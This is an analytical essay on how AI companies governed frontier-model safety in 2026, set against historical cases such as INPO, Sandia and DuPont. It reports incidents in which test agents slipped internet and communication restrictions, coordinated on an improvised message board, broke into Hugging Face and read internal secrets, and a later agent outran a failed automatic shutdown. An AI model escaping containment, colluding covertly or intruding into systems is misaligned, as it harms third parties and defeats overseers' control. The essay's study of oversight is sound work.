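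Independent review has grown, mostly at the companies' invitation. Under OpenAI's framework, the company decides when a model needs outside testing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that began in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Their assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The rules cover interviews with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The pilot is closer to INPO's visits to nuclear plants than to a laboratory test of a finished model, because the assessors can examine the organisation as well as its models.

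METR has tried a similar approach across several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of companies' release schedules. Unlike INPO, METR has no regulator or insurer backing it.

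The companies can also change their own rules. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews a proposed change to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and management decides, unless the board steps in. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust. Google revises its laboratory's framework itself. None of the companies needs an outsider's consent or has to announce changes in advance, which NIH came to do for its recombinant DNA guidelines. OpenAI wrote a separate document to meet its legal duties, and it promises only to publish any material change to that document within 30 days of making the change.

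Outsiders learn a good deal from the reports that all three companies publish about their models, more than the public ever learned from INPO. OpenAI promises to publish the scope and results of its tests and its reasons for releasing a model, but it can redact them. It has also described the confidentiality terms that its outside testers accept.

METR's experience gives some idea of how such terms work. In 2025 it reviewed the methods OpenAI had used to assess the risks of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI read METR's report before publication and asked it to remove one passage. METR (2025) discloses that the passage compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had responded to a request for clearer criteria for its Preparedness thresholds. METR's conclusions did not change, but readers lost evidence about whether OpenAI had acted on the request.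 The companies in METR's 2026 exercise also decided which private information METR could publish.

### The legal minimum

The law now requires some of this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new frontier model, notify the state of critical safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both laws, covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the company's Preparedness Framework. Neither law requires companies to get government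 permission before releasing a model. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement but argues that a licensing system now exists in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and OpenAI at first limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

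## How the AI companies' structures performed in 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals mainly with models the company plans to release, but the worst incident OpenAI reported in 2026 came from a model it never meant to release.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The models worked as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work without internet access and, in most cases, without contact with one another. They got around both restrictions, looked for answers to the test on other companies' systems, and broke into Hugging Face.

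Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and the agents rarely gave up on them. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it did not affect its customers' data.

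### What OpenAI's staff knew beforehand

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the message board. The people on call decided the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's servers.

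The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, although another team had seen an agent using it about six weeks earlier. This fits what Diane Vaughan called structural secrecy. It also resembles the failure, before the accident at Three Mile Island, to pass on what operators had learned at Davis-Besse. The June decision was a different kind of failure, because the people on call had the evidence and decided to carry on. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, who must respond and who can stop a run. The old rules had apparently left much of this to the judgement of whoever was on duty.

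OpenAI argues that better monitoring would have helped. Before the incident, it already used software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run the software on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This evidence is weaker than it seems because OpenAI had improved the software using what it learned from the incident. An alert alone would not have been enough either, as the one on 27 June showed.

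OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying post that they "should have". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was disappointed by how little the company said about its decision-making and safety culture (Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*).

### Eight weeks from first sighting to disclosure

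Hugging Face's own staff detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July. The announcement came quickly after the alert, but it was ten days after the break-in and about eight weeks after OpenAI's staff had first seen agents on the internet without permission.

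OpenAI might have disclosed the incident anyway, but Hugging Face had already announced it, and staying silent would have been risky. Further details came out slowly, and Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI hard to explain more. OpenAI added to its statement on 28 and 29 July, gave a talk at a security conference in early August, and published the technical report on 26 August. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company that same week, and other state attorneys general had already asked it to preserve documents.

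Regulation might not have forced the disclosure. Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover a model that a company uses only internally (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI (2026) said in its July statement that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the investigation. It planned to take the findings to that committee and to the Safety Advisory Group once the investigation was complete. The bodies named in the Preparedness Framework therefore had a role in the investigation, but in OpenAI's account they had none in the decisions of May, June and early July. OpenAI also let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate why the models behaved as they did. The two groups published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's, and Mowshowitz found it far more revealing.

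### The first pause and the Astra model

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the company had never before paused development over safety.

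OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Forlini writes that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at that threshold, but OpenAI did not cite that promise when it explained the pause.

The dates also suggest that the promise did not trigger the pause. On 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense, so it had probably begun by 4 August. OpenAI decided only on 7 August that Astra might be Critical. The pause therefore looks like a decision by OpenAI's leaders, made after a public failure and before their own rule required it. They deserve credit for acting on a possibility, since DuPont had waited almost 13 years for stronger evidence about CFCs.

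The written rule seems to have mattered more after 7 August. OpenAI applied its strictest security requirements to Astra and extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. Much of the work on Astra stopped until staff could move it to more secure systems, but some continued because it already met the new requirements. OpenAI had promised a halt, but in practice it decided for itself, job by job, what could continue. It estimated that the monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of whatever it monitored.

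Anthropic did not pause. It pointed to its 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to slow down as long as its safeguards held (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). In Anthropic's view, these safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

Yet Sabin reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, both Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real-world systems during testing before release. These incidents make Anthropic's argument harder to accept without evidence that it had since fixed the cause. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI's disclosure encouraged its rivals to make theirs.

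In November METR, an outside group, reported that Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up the development of its models. The report worried people who fear that AI could soon build more powerful AI without much human involvement.

### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

On 17 August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report the next day and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

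Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now each handle one kind of risk, Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The two accounts differ on whether this amounts to disbanding the preparedness team. Constantin argued in the original article, published before OpenAI responded, that no single team could now see all the risks together.

Jain could still coordinate the parts, and specialists may do better work close to the people who build the models. But OpenAI had just had a serious incident in which one group did not know what another had seen, and dividing the work further clearly risked repeating that failure. Management made this change itself. The *Financial Times* had linked it to streamlining before a stock market listing. If that is right, the change was partly a result of production pressure.

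### The September disclosures and the second pause

By September OpenAI was keeping a public log, arranged by month, of incidents in which its models had affected other organisations. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the cause was misalignment, meaning that the models had pursued their tasks in ways their developers did not intend. The log was useful because it let other companies learn from less serious cases too. INPO circulates similar lessons among nuclear operators, but on a private website. OpenAI seems to have published its log by choice, though state officials were investigating the company at the time.

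The next serious incident came on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but it reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the agent ran for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported the failed shutdown.

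If the alert was serious enough to fall under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, the run continued about two hours past the limit. Detection had improved a great deal since May, when agents reached the internet and the tests went on for weeks. The ability to stop a run had improved less, and the people meant to back up the automatic system did not act quickly.

OpenAI explained that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet", as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), but this assumption was false. Toby Ord and his colleagues had described a similar problem with particle colliders, where the chance that a safety argument is flawed can matter more than the risk estimated in it. OpenAI's safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect a successful attempt, and that assumption was correct.

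After stopping the run, OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. This went further than the August pause. OpenAI stated in advance that before the pause could end, staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap and then test the system again by attacking it. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed in offline environments on 1 October, after 11 days.

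People at OpenAI made the decision to stop everything themselves, since the automatic system had failed and the 30-minute rule covered only the activity that triggered an alert. OpenAI also decided for itself when it had met its conditions for restarting. Still, it stopped work on its most valuable models twice in about two months, despite facing strong rivals.

### Safety cases and the White House accord

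On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases. They cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents where a model behaves in unintended ways. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings complexity that nobody has seen before.

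The guidelines are sensible, but OpenAI was still working on a framework to make them formal. The September incident had just shown how a safety case can fail. An outside reviewer might have questioned the assumption about internet access before OpenAI relied on it.

By November OpenAI had a firmer procedure that required a review before each wider use of a model. OpenAI also kept frontier training off the live internet and had its strongest models test the containment continually. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This takes the decision away from the person on call, who made the wrong one in June. But OpenAI now relies more on the kind of automatic stop that failed in September, so it needs to test that stop often.

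Governments had less direct influence on these changes. On 9 September OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The White House document that followed on 29 September was only "morally binding". Such a promise has the same weakness as DuPont's, because the company that made it can also decide what counts as keeping it.

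The accord had some effect, since OpenAI presented its later programme of outside assessments as a way of meeting its commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, found this plausible but objected that OpenAI cited the accord and left out a stronger promise that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had made on 12 September. A weak agreement can do harm if a company uses it to replace a stronger commitment.

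### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

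The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Both sides could be partly right. A company that holds dangerous models needs rules about sensitive information, and the researchers may have broken one. But the dismissals could frighten other employees even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Staff who work with an outside assessor now have to wonder which conversations could get them fired. The written policy gave OpenAI a reason to act, but management chose dismissal over a lesser penalty.

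The episode matters because many of the year's warnings depended on employees. An OpenAI team saw the first signs in May, before any outsider could have known. If employees now keep doubts like these to themselves, better monitoring software will not fully make up for the lost warnings.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Anthropic was the first of the two companies to pledge that independent evaluators could work inside it with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. Rivalry seems to have led OpenAI to promise more, although it usually gives companies a reason to cut safety work. OpenAI was also already under pressure from the Hugging Face incident.

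The details were less generous. On 22 September OpenAI set out principles for outside assessors, one of which was that a company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). When OpenAI announced its pilot on 16 November, each of the four organisations had a different task:

- Apollo Research sent six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its right to explain publicly the limits of its work as essential.
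- METR was to look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests had missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, and could set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce agreed to spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating, as explained in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire was to study the models' internal workings, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

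Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

Under its terms, Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. These terms are better than ones that give an outside reviewer no right to mention the gaps, but readers may still have to take important findings on trust.

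The main complaint was about access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

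The critics have the better argument here. One team had seen the most important fact about the Hugging Face incident before July, but the leaders in charge did not know it. An assessor is most likely to find a fact like that by reading internal messages or talking to someone management did not choose. Documents and test results help an assessor check a company's claims, but they may not show what the company has overlooked.

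OpenAI also controls what happens after an assessment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such work "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on development decisions. The assessors at OpenAI rely mainly on publicity for that influence, whereas INPO's inspectors can count on insurers and a federal regulator to take an interest in a bad grade.

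### A common limit on AI's abilities

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. A company that reached a limit would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further, and the limits would change as safety methods improved. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI reasons that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, so all of them need to know that the same rule applies to everyone. Anthropic had used much the same argument in February to withdraw its promise to pause.

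OpenAI wanted the first check to concentrate on how well people can monitor a model, but it did not say where the threshold should be or how a company would pass. It suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a text has N words and the model gives the actual word in position i a probability of pᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing each time among ten equally likely words. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. In practice, models predict fragments of words, and companies would have to use the same text and the same fragments for a fair comparison. Perplexity is useful because it gives companies a single number to track as their models improve. OpenAI published its own figures to start the process.

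Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it much better at predicting text.

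The Hugging Face incident makes this last objection serious. OpenAI's investigation found that during one reinforcement learning run, agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore encourage more of the training in which this behaviour had appeared. Both companies published their figures after a year of incidents and public pressure, though no written rule required it, and neither had yet accepted a limit that someone else could enforce.

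## Which lessons carry over to AI companies

In the seven historical cases, the people who judged an unprecedented danger were rarely both independent of the work and able to stop it.

| Case | Who named the danger? | Who judged it? | Could they stop the work? | What could outsiders see? | How was the judgement later tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos and the atmosphere | Teller, a physicist on the project | His colleagues | Only informally | Almost nothing until 1946 | Fusion measurements and a 1979 recalculation |
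| Sandia's weapon safety | Its own engineers | A safety department and military committees | No, they could only advise and dissent | Little until 1990 | Crashes, burned-parts tests, the Drell panel |
| AEC and power reactors | The AEC's advisers, later outside critics | AEC staff and commissioners | The commissioners could, the advisers could not | Little before 1957, more afterwards | Idaho tests, Three Mile Island |
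| INPO | Kemeny's commission, after an accident | Inspectors, many from other utilities | No, but the NRC could | Not the grades | Shutdown rates, the hole at Davis-Besse |
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists in the field | Asilomar, then NIH's committee | NIH could cut off grants | Most of it, after 1976 | The Falmouth review, the polyoma tests |
| DuPont and CFCs | Two university chemists | DuPont | Yes, but it waited almost 13 years | The promise and the published science | Measured ozone loss |
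| Particle colliders | Physicists and a letter to a magazine | Physicists, mostly chosen by the laboratories | No | The published reports | Critics' recalculations, collider data |

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, came closest to having both independence and the power to stop the work, since it had no stake in recombinant DNA research and could halt it locally. Elsewhere, whoever could stop the work usually wanted it to continue. Several of these oversight structures were still useful, but they relied on outside support, such as an agency that paid for the research or an insurance bill that every company shared. An AI company that copies the structure without that support may gain very little.

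### Expert panels and safety departments

The collider panels could rely on stable physics. Cosmic rays had produced similar collisions for billions of years, and a sound argument about protons in 2008 would still be sound ten years later. But no theory predicts everything a new AI model will be able to do, so a panel's verdict on a model covers only that model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which simulates ways of organising AI testing, calls the audit of a model before release "a moving target" and adds that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than in drug trials or aircraft inspections.

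Some of the panels' methods are still worth copying. The Los Alamos physicists assumed the worst about every quantity they had not measured, and OpenAI does something similar when it treats test scores as a lower bound on a model's abilities. Adrian Kent's recommendation for colliders, that a second team try to refute the safety argument, would also work for AI.

Sandia's safety department depended on persistence and on being able to bypass its own managers. Robert Peurifoy campaigned for nearly 16 years before the Secretary of Defense took the missiles off alert, and he rose to vice president during that time. AI companies employ many capable safety staff, but OpenAI has no stated rule that a dissent must reach its board. It also fired three safety researchers in October 2026.

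Barkett and colleagues propose that companies document every safety objection, answer it in writing, and escalate it through a channel that bypasses managers with deadlines. A company could adopt this rule on its own.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, goes further and proposes an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American brokers under government supervision. The new body would license each company's safety officers, who would form a committee across companies with direct access to the body's board. That would give them something like the minority opinions that Sandia's engineers used. The licence would belong to the officer rather than the employer, which might make dissent less risky for the officer's career.

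### Numerical targets

Sandia's one-in-a-million limit was useful because its engineers could redesign a weapon around a few parts whose failure rates they could test. Nobody can calculate a failure rate for an AI model this way, because a model has no comparable parts. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework quantifies the size of a harm, such as thousands of deaths, but sets no maximum probability for it.

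In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan say they think AI can still borrow the basic parts of risk management from industries such as nuclear energy and aviation. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) is less hopeful about how people set thresholds in practice. It warns of a "race to the bottom" in military uses of AI and argues that general-purpose models should have to meet the same thresholds as other safety-critical systems.

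Anyone who sets a numerical risk limit should first decide what it applies to, which Sandia's early specifications left unclear. Suppose a regulator allowed each new model a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If five companies each released four models a year, they would release 200 models in a decade, with a combined chance of catastrophe of about 2 per cent. A limit for each model is therefore little guide to overall safety unless there is also a limit for the whole industry.

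A target can help even if nobody can verify it precisely, because it can determine who has to show that it is met. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal for "affirmative safety", in which developers must show that their work keeps certain risks below limits set in advance. Without measurable failure rates, though, the developer's evidence would be mostly argument, and someone independent would have to judge it.

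### Graded containment

Biologists followed NIH's containment levels partly because NIH paid for their research. AI companies have no such funder, just as Genentech had none. As a substitute, Thomas suggests that the government buy AI only from companies that meet approved standards. This would have some effect, but a company that lost federal contracts could still sell to everyone else, whereas a university biologist without grants often could not continue working.

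The biosafety levels also depended on the organism staying the same. Once biologists had shown that a weakened strain died outside the laboratory, the result held for every laboratory that used the strain. Each new AI model is more like a new strain, so Anthropic, which borrowed the idea of levels from biosafety, has to decide again for each model which level is appropriate.

The NIH's practice of giving the public 30 days' notice of rule changes would be easier to copy. An AI company could promise the same notice before it weakens a safeguard, so outsiders could object in time to affect the decision.

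### Could AI companies have their own INPO?

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied aviation and nuclear power, where groups of companies have been key to improving safety. They draw four lessons from each industry and use them to make five recommendations for AI industry groups and two for national regulators. They wrote with two new groups in mind, the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies founded, and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. They argue that voluntary schemes can use companies' expertise and resources to address new risks without burdening the companies excessively.

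Much of INPO's inspection procedure would transfer to AI companies. A visiting team could spend two weeks on a company's records and two weeks on site. INPO's inspectors watch operators handle simulated emergencies. AI inspectors could similarly send a false alert to the staff on call and time how long they take to stop a training run. Such a drill would have tested the weakness that let an OpenAI agent run for two and a half hours after an alert in September 2026. The team could also ask to read internal messages, which OpenAI's current assessors cannot do.

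INPO's methods would be harder to apply to AI because there are only a handful of frontier companies. INPO can borrow inspectors from many utilities, but most inspectors borrowed from AI companies would be direct rivals of the company they inspected. INPO also shares lessons without naming the plant, but everyone could probably guess which AI company a lesson came from.

Trade secrets are a related problem, as they were for the oil companies, because an inspector from a rival might see how an AI company trains its best model. Hatz cites Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology required a lot of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Permanent inspectors would reduce this risk, and AI companies could afford them. Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer's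 pay, so a team of 20 would cost about $20 million a year, roughly a fifth of INPO's 2010 budget.

The reasons utilities comply would be harder to reproduce. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) repeats a common saying in the nuclear industry, "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere". One nuclear official told Claims Journal, in *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), that he returned calls from INPO's chief executive immediately, and that the companies knew "we sink or swim together". AI companies have nothing like the utilities' shared liability pool of about $15 billion. If five companies split a pool of that size equally, each would pay $3 billion.

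AI companies also compete for the same customers, which most utilities in 1979 did not. A customer who loses confidence in one company's model can switch to another's within a day, so a rival's accident might even bring in business. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, calls the largest AI firms "hostages of one another" and recommends the nuclear industry as a blueprint. But one of his reasons is that when one firm pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow, and this fear of falling behind gives them a reason to relax their own standards. Utilities had a reason to restrain one another, because each could suffer from another's accident.

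A bad enough accident could bring restrictions on every AI company, giving them a shared fate like that of the nuclear utilities. Congress could also create that shared fate in advance through liability law, and Hatz's review includes work that considers nuclear liability as a precedent. Until then, AI companies probably fear losing to a rival more than they fear a rival's accident.

### A regulator behind the peers

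INPO also relies on the NRC, which can close a plant. Hoover Institution (2026), a working paper on AI and global security, gives several other examples of industry bodies backed by an agency, such as aviation groups that rely on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for enforcement.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been planning their own standards body for AI. OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called in July for an organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that the body would set standards for testing and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody had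 set out what enforcement powers it would have. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration, so they planned to go ahead without federal oversight. They hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

The proposed authority is modeled on FINRA, but FINRA works under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can rewrite its rules. Without a supervisor, the new authority would be more like Responsible Care, a chemical industry program whose members reduced their emissions no faster than other companies.

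Thomas's design shows how much is missing. He would make membership compulsory for any company whose model took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, a threshold that only a few models now reach. The board would have two or three more independent members than industry members. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, a government supervisor could impose its own. Inspectors would examine models that companies use only internally, such as the one behind the Hugging Face breach. A charge on companies that sell computing power would pay for the work, so no single developer could threaten to withdraw funding. Thomas thinks the full design needs an act of Congress, partly because antitrust law limits what competitors can agree to.

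The authority has critics on two sides. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, accepts a narrow role for such bodies but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. Thomas accepts that existing companies would want membership rules that suit themselves, so he would let the supervisor set the rules. This partly answers Gomez's accusation, provided that a supervisor exists.

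Some government pressure already exists. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* lists state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and voluntary testing with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026 the federal government also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, but it used export controls and informal negotiation, so a company could not know what standard would have satisfied it. Nuclear utilities obey INPO partly because a good record there makes trouble with the NRC less likely. AI companies could not count on the same benefit from a good inspection report until the government explained what would lead it to act.

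AI companies could begin peer inspections and share incident reports now, and both would probably catch some problems early. But peer pressure is unlikely to stop a company that has decided to continue. At Peach Bottom, INPO's pressure failed to do so for 27 months, even though it had far more support than peer pressure among AI companies would have.

### Conditional promises

DuPont acted on its promise only when an outside panel had measured the damage, CFCs brought in just 2 per cent of its sales, and a treaty was about to restrict its competitors as well. In 1975 CFCs were already a small share of sales, but the other two conditions were missing, and DuPont kept making them.

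OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves whether their conditions for a pause have been met, their models are their main product, and no binding rule yet holds their rivals to the same limit. Google is somewhat closer to DuPont because it earns most of its money elsewhere. The common limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 would help hold rivals to the same standard, and companies could name an outside body to decide whether a condition has been met. A pause will always be expensive for a company that sells little besides its models, so its promise has to leave it less room to interpret the evidence than DuPont had.

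### The argument over nuclear comparisons

Four of the seven cases are nuclear, and people disagree about whether nuclear history is a useful guide to AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history. They fall into four groups: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger.

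Hatz replies that most of the value of studying nuclear history does not depend on AI closely resembling nuclear technology. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, and failures to avoid, such as the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since governments once took similar ones seriously. Hatz also sees a benefit in learning that a particular nuclear policy would not work for AI.

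This defence could justify any comparison, because it counts a comparison as useful whether or not it fits. Hatz also included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, which favours writers who already found the comparison helpful. The review is therefore good evidence of how researchers use nuclear history, but much weaker evidence that their advice is sound. The group of works most relevant to companies, on domestic safety regulation, is also one of the most optimistic in the review.

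Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The one parallel she accepts is that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone on a model release with great consequences. But a launch kills people directly, whereas a released model does its harm later, when people misuse it on a large scale. She also quotes two writers who find no nuclear equivalent to publicly releasing a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve.

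Her objection holds for weapons and for reactors, which stay on their sites under trained operators. It applies much less to CFCs, which DuPont sold all over the world. The harm came years later, from millions of spray cans and refrigerators that DuPont did not control. CFCs are a better precedent for the dangers of a released model than anything at Los Alamos. For models that a company is still testing, Sandia and the reactor operators are closer precedents, because the danger is inside the organisation and its own staff have to catch it.

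LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons.

### Are AI companies drifting?

Barkett and colleagues draw lessons from accidents instead of weapons. They discuss *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019 after software responded to faulty sensor data by pushing the aircraft's nose down. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on behalf of the FAA, and FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns. Barkett and colleagues see the same arrangement at AI companies, which write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed.

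The parallel with Boeing's self-certification is close, but the term "erosion of independent oversight" fits AI companies less well. Boeing had a strong regulator that gradually came to trust it too much. AI companies have never had a strong regulator, though outside assessors have recently gained access. Independent oversight of these companies has not yet developed, so restoring an earlier standard would not solve the problem.

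Barkett and colleagues admit that they cannot prove AI companies are drifting, because the full evidence would exist only after a disaster. An engineer can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning. AI researchers have written far more about these risks than people at NASA or Boeing had at a similar stage, although Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough. They also concede that they treat companies and governments too much alike.

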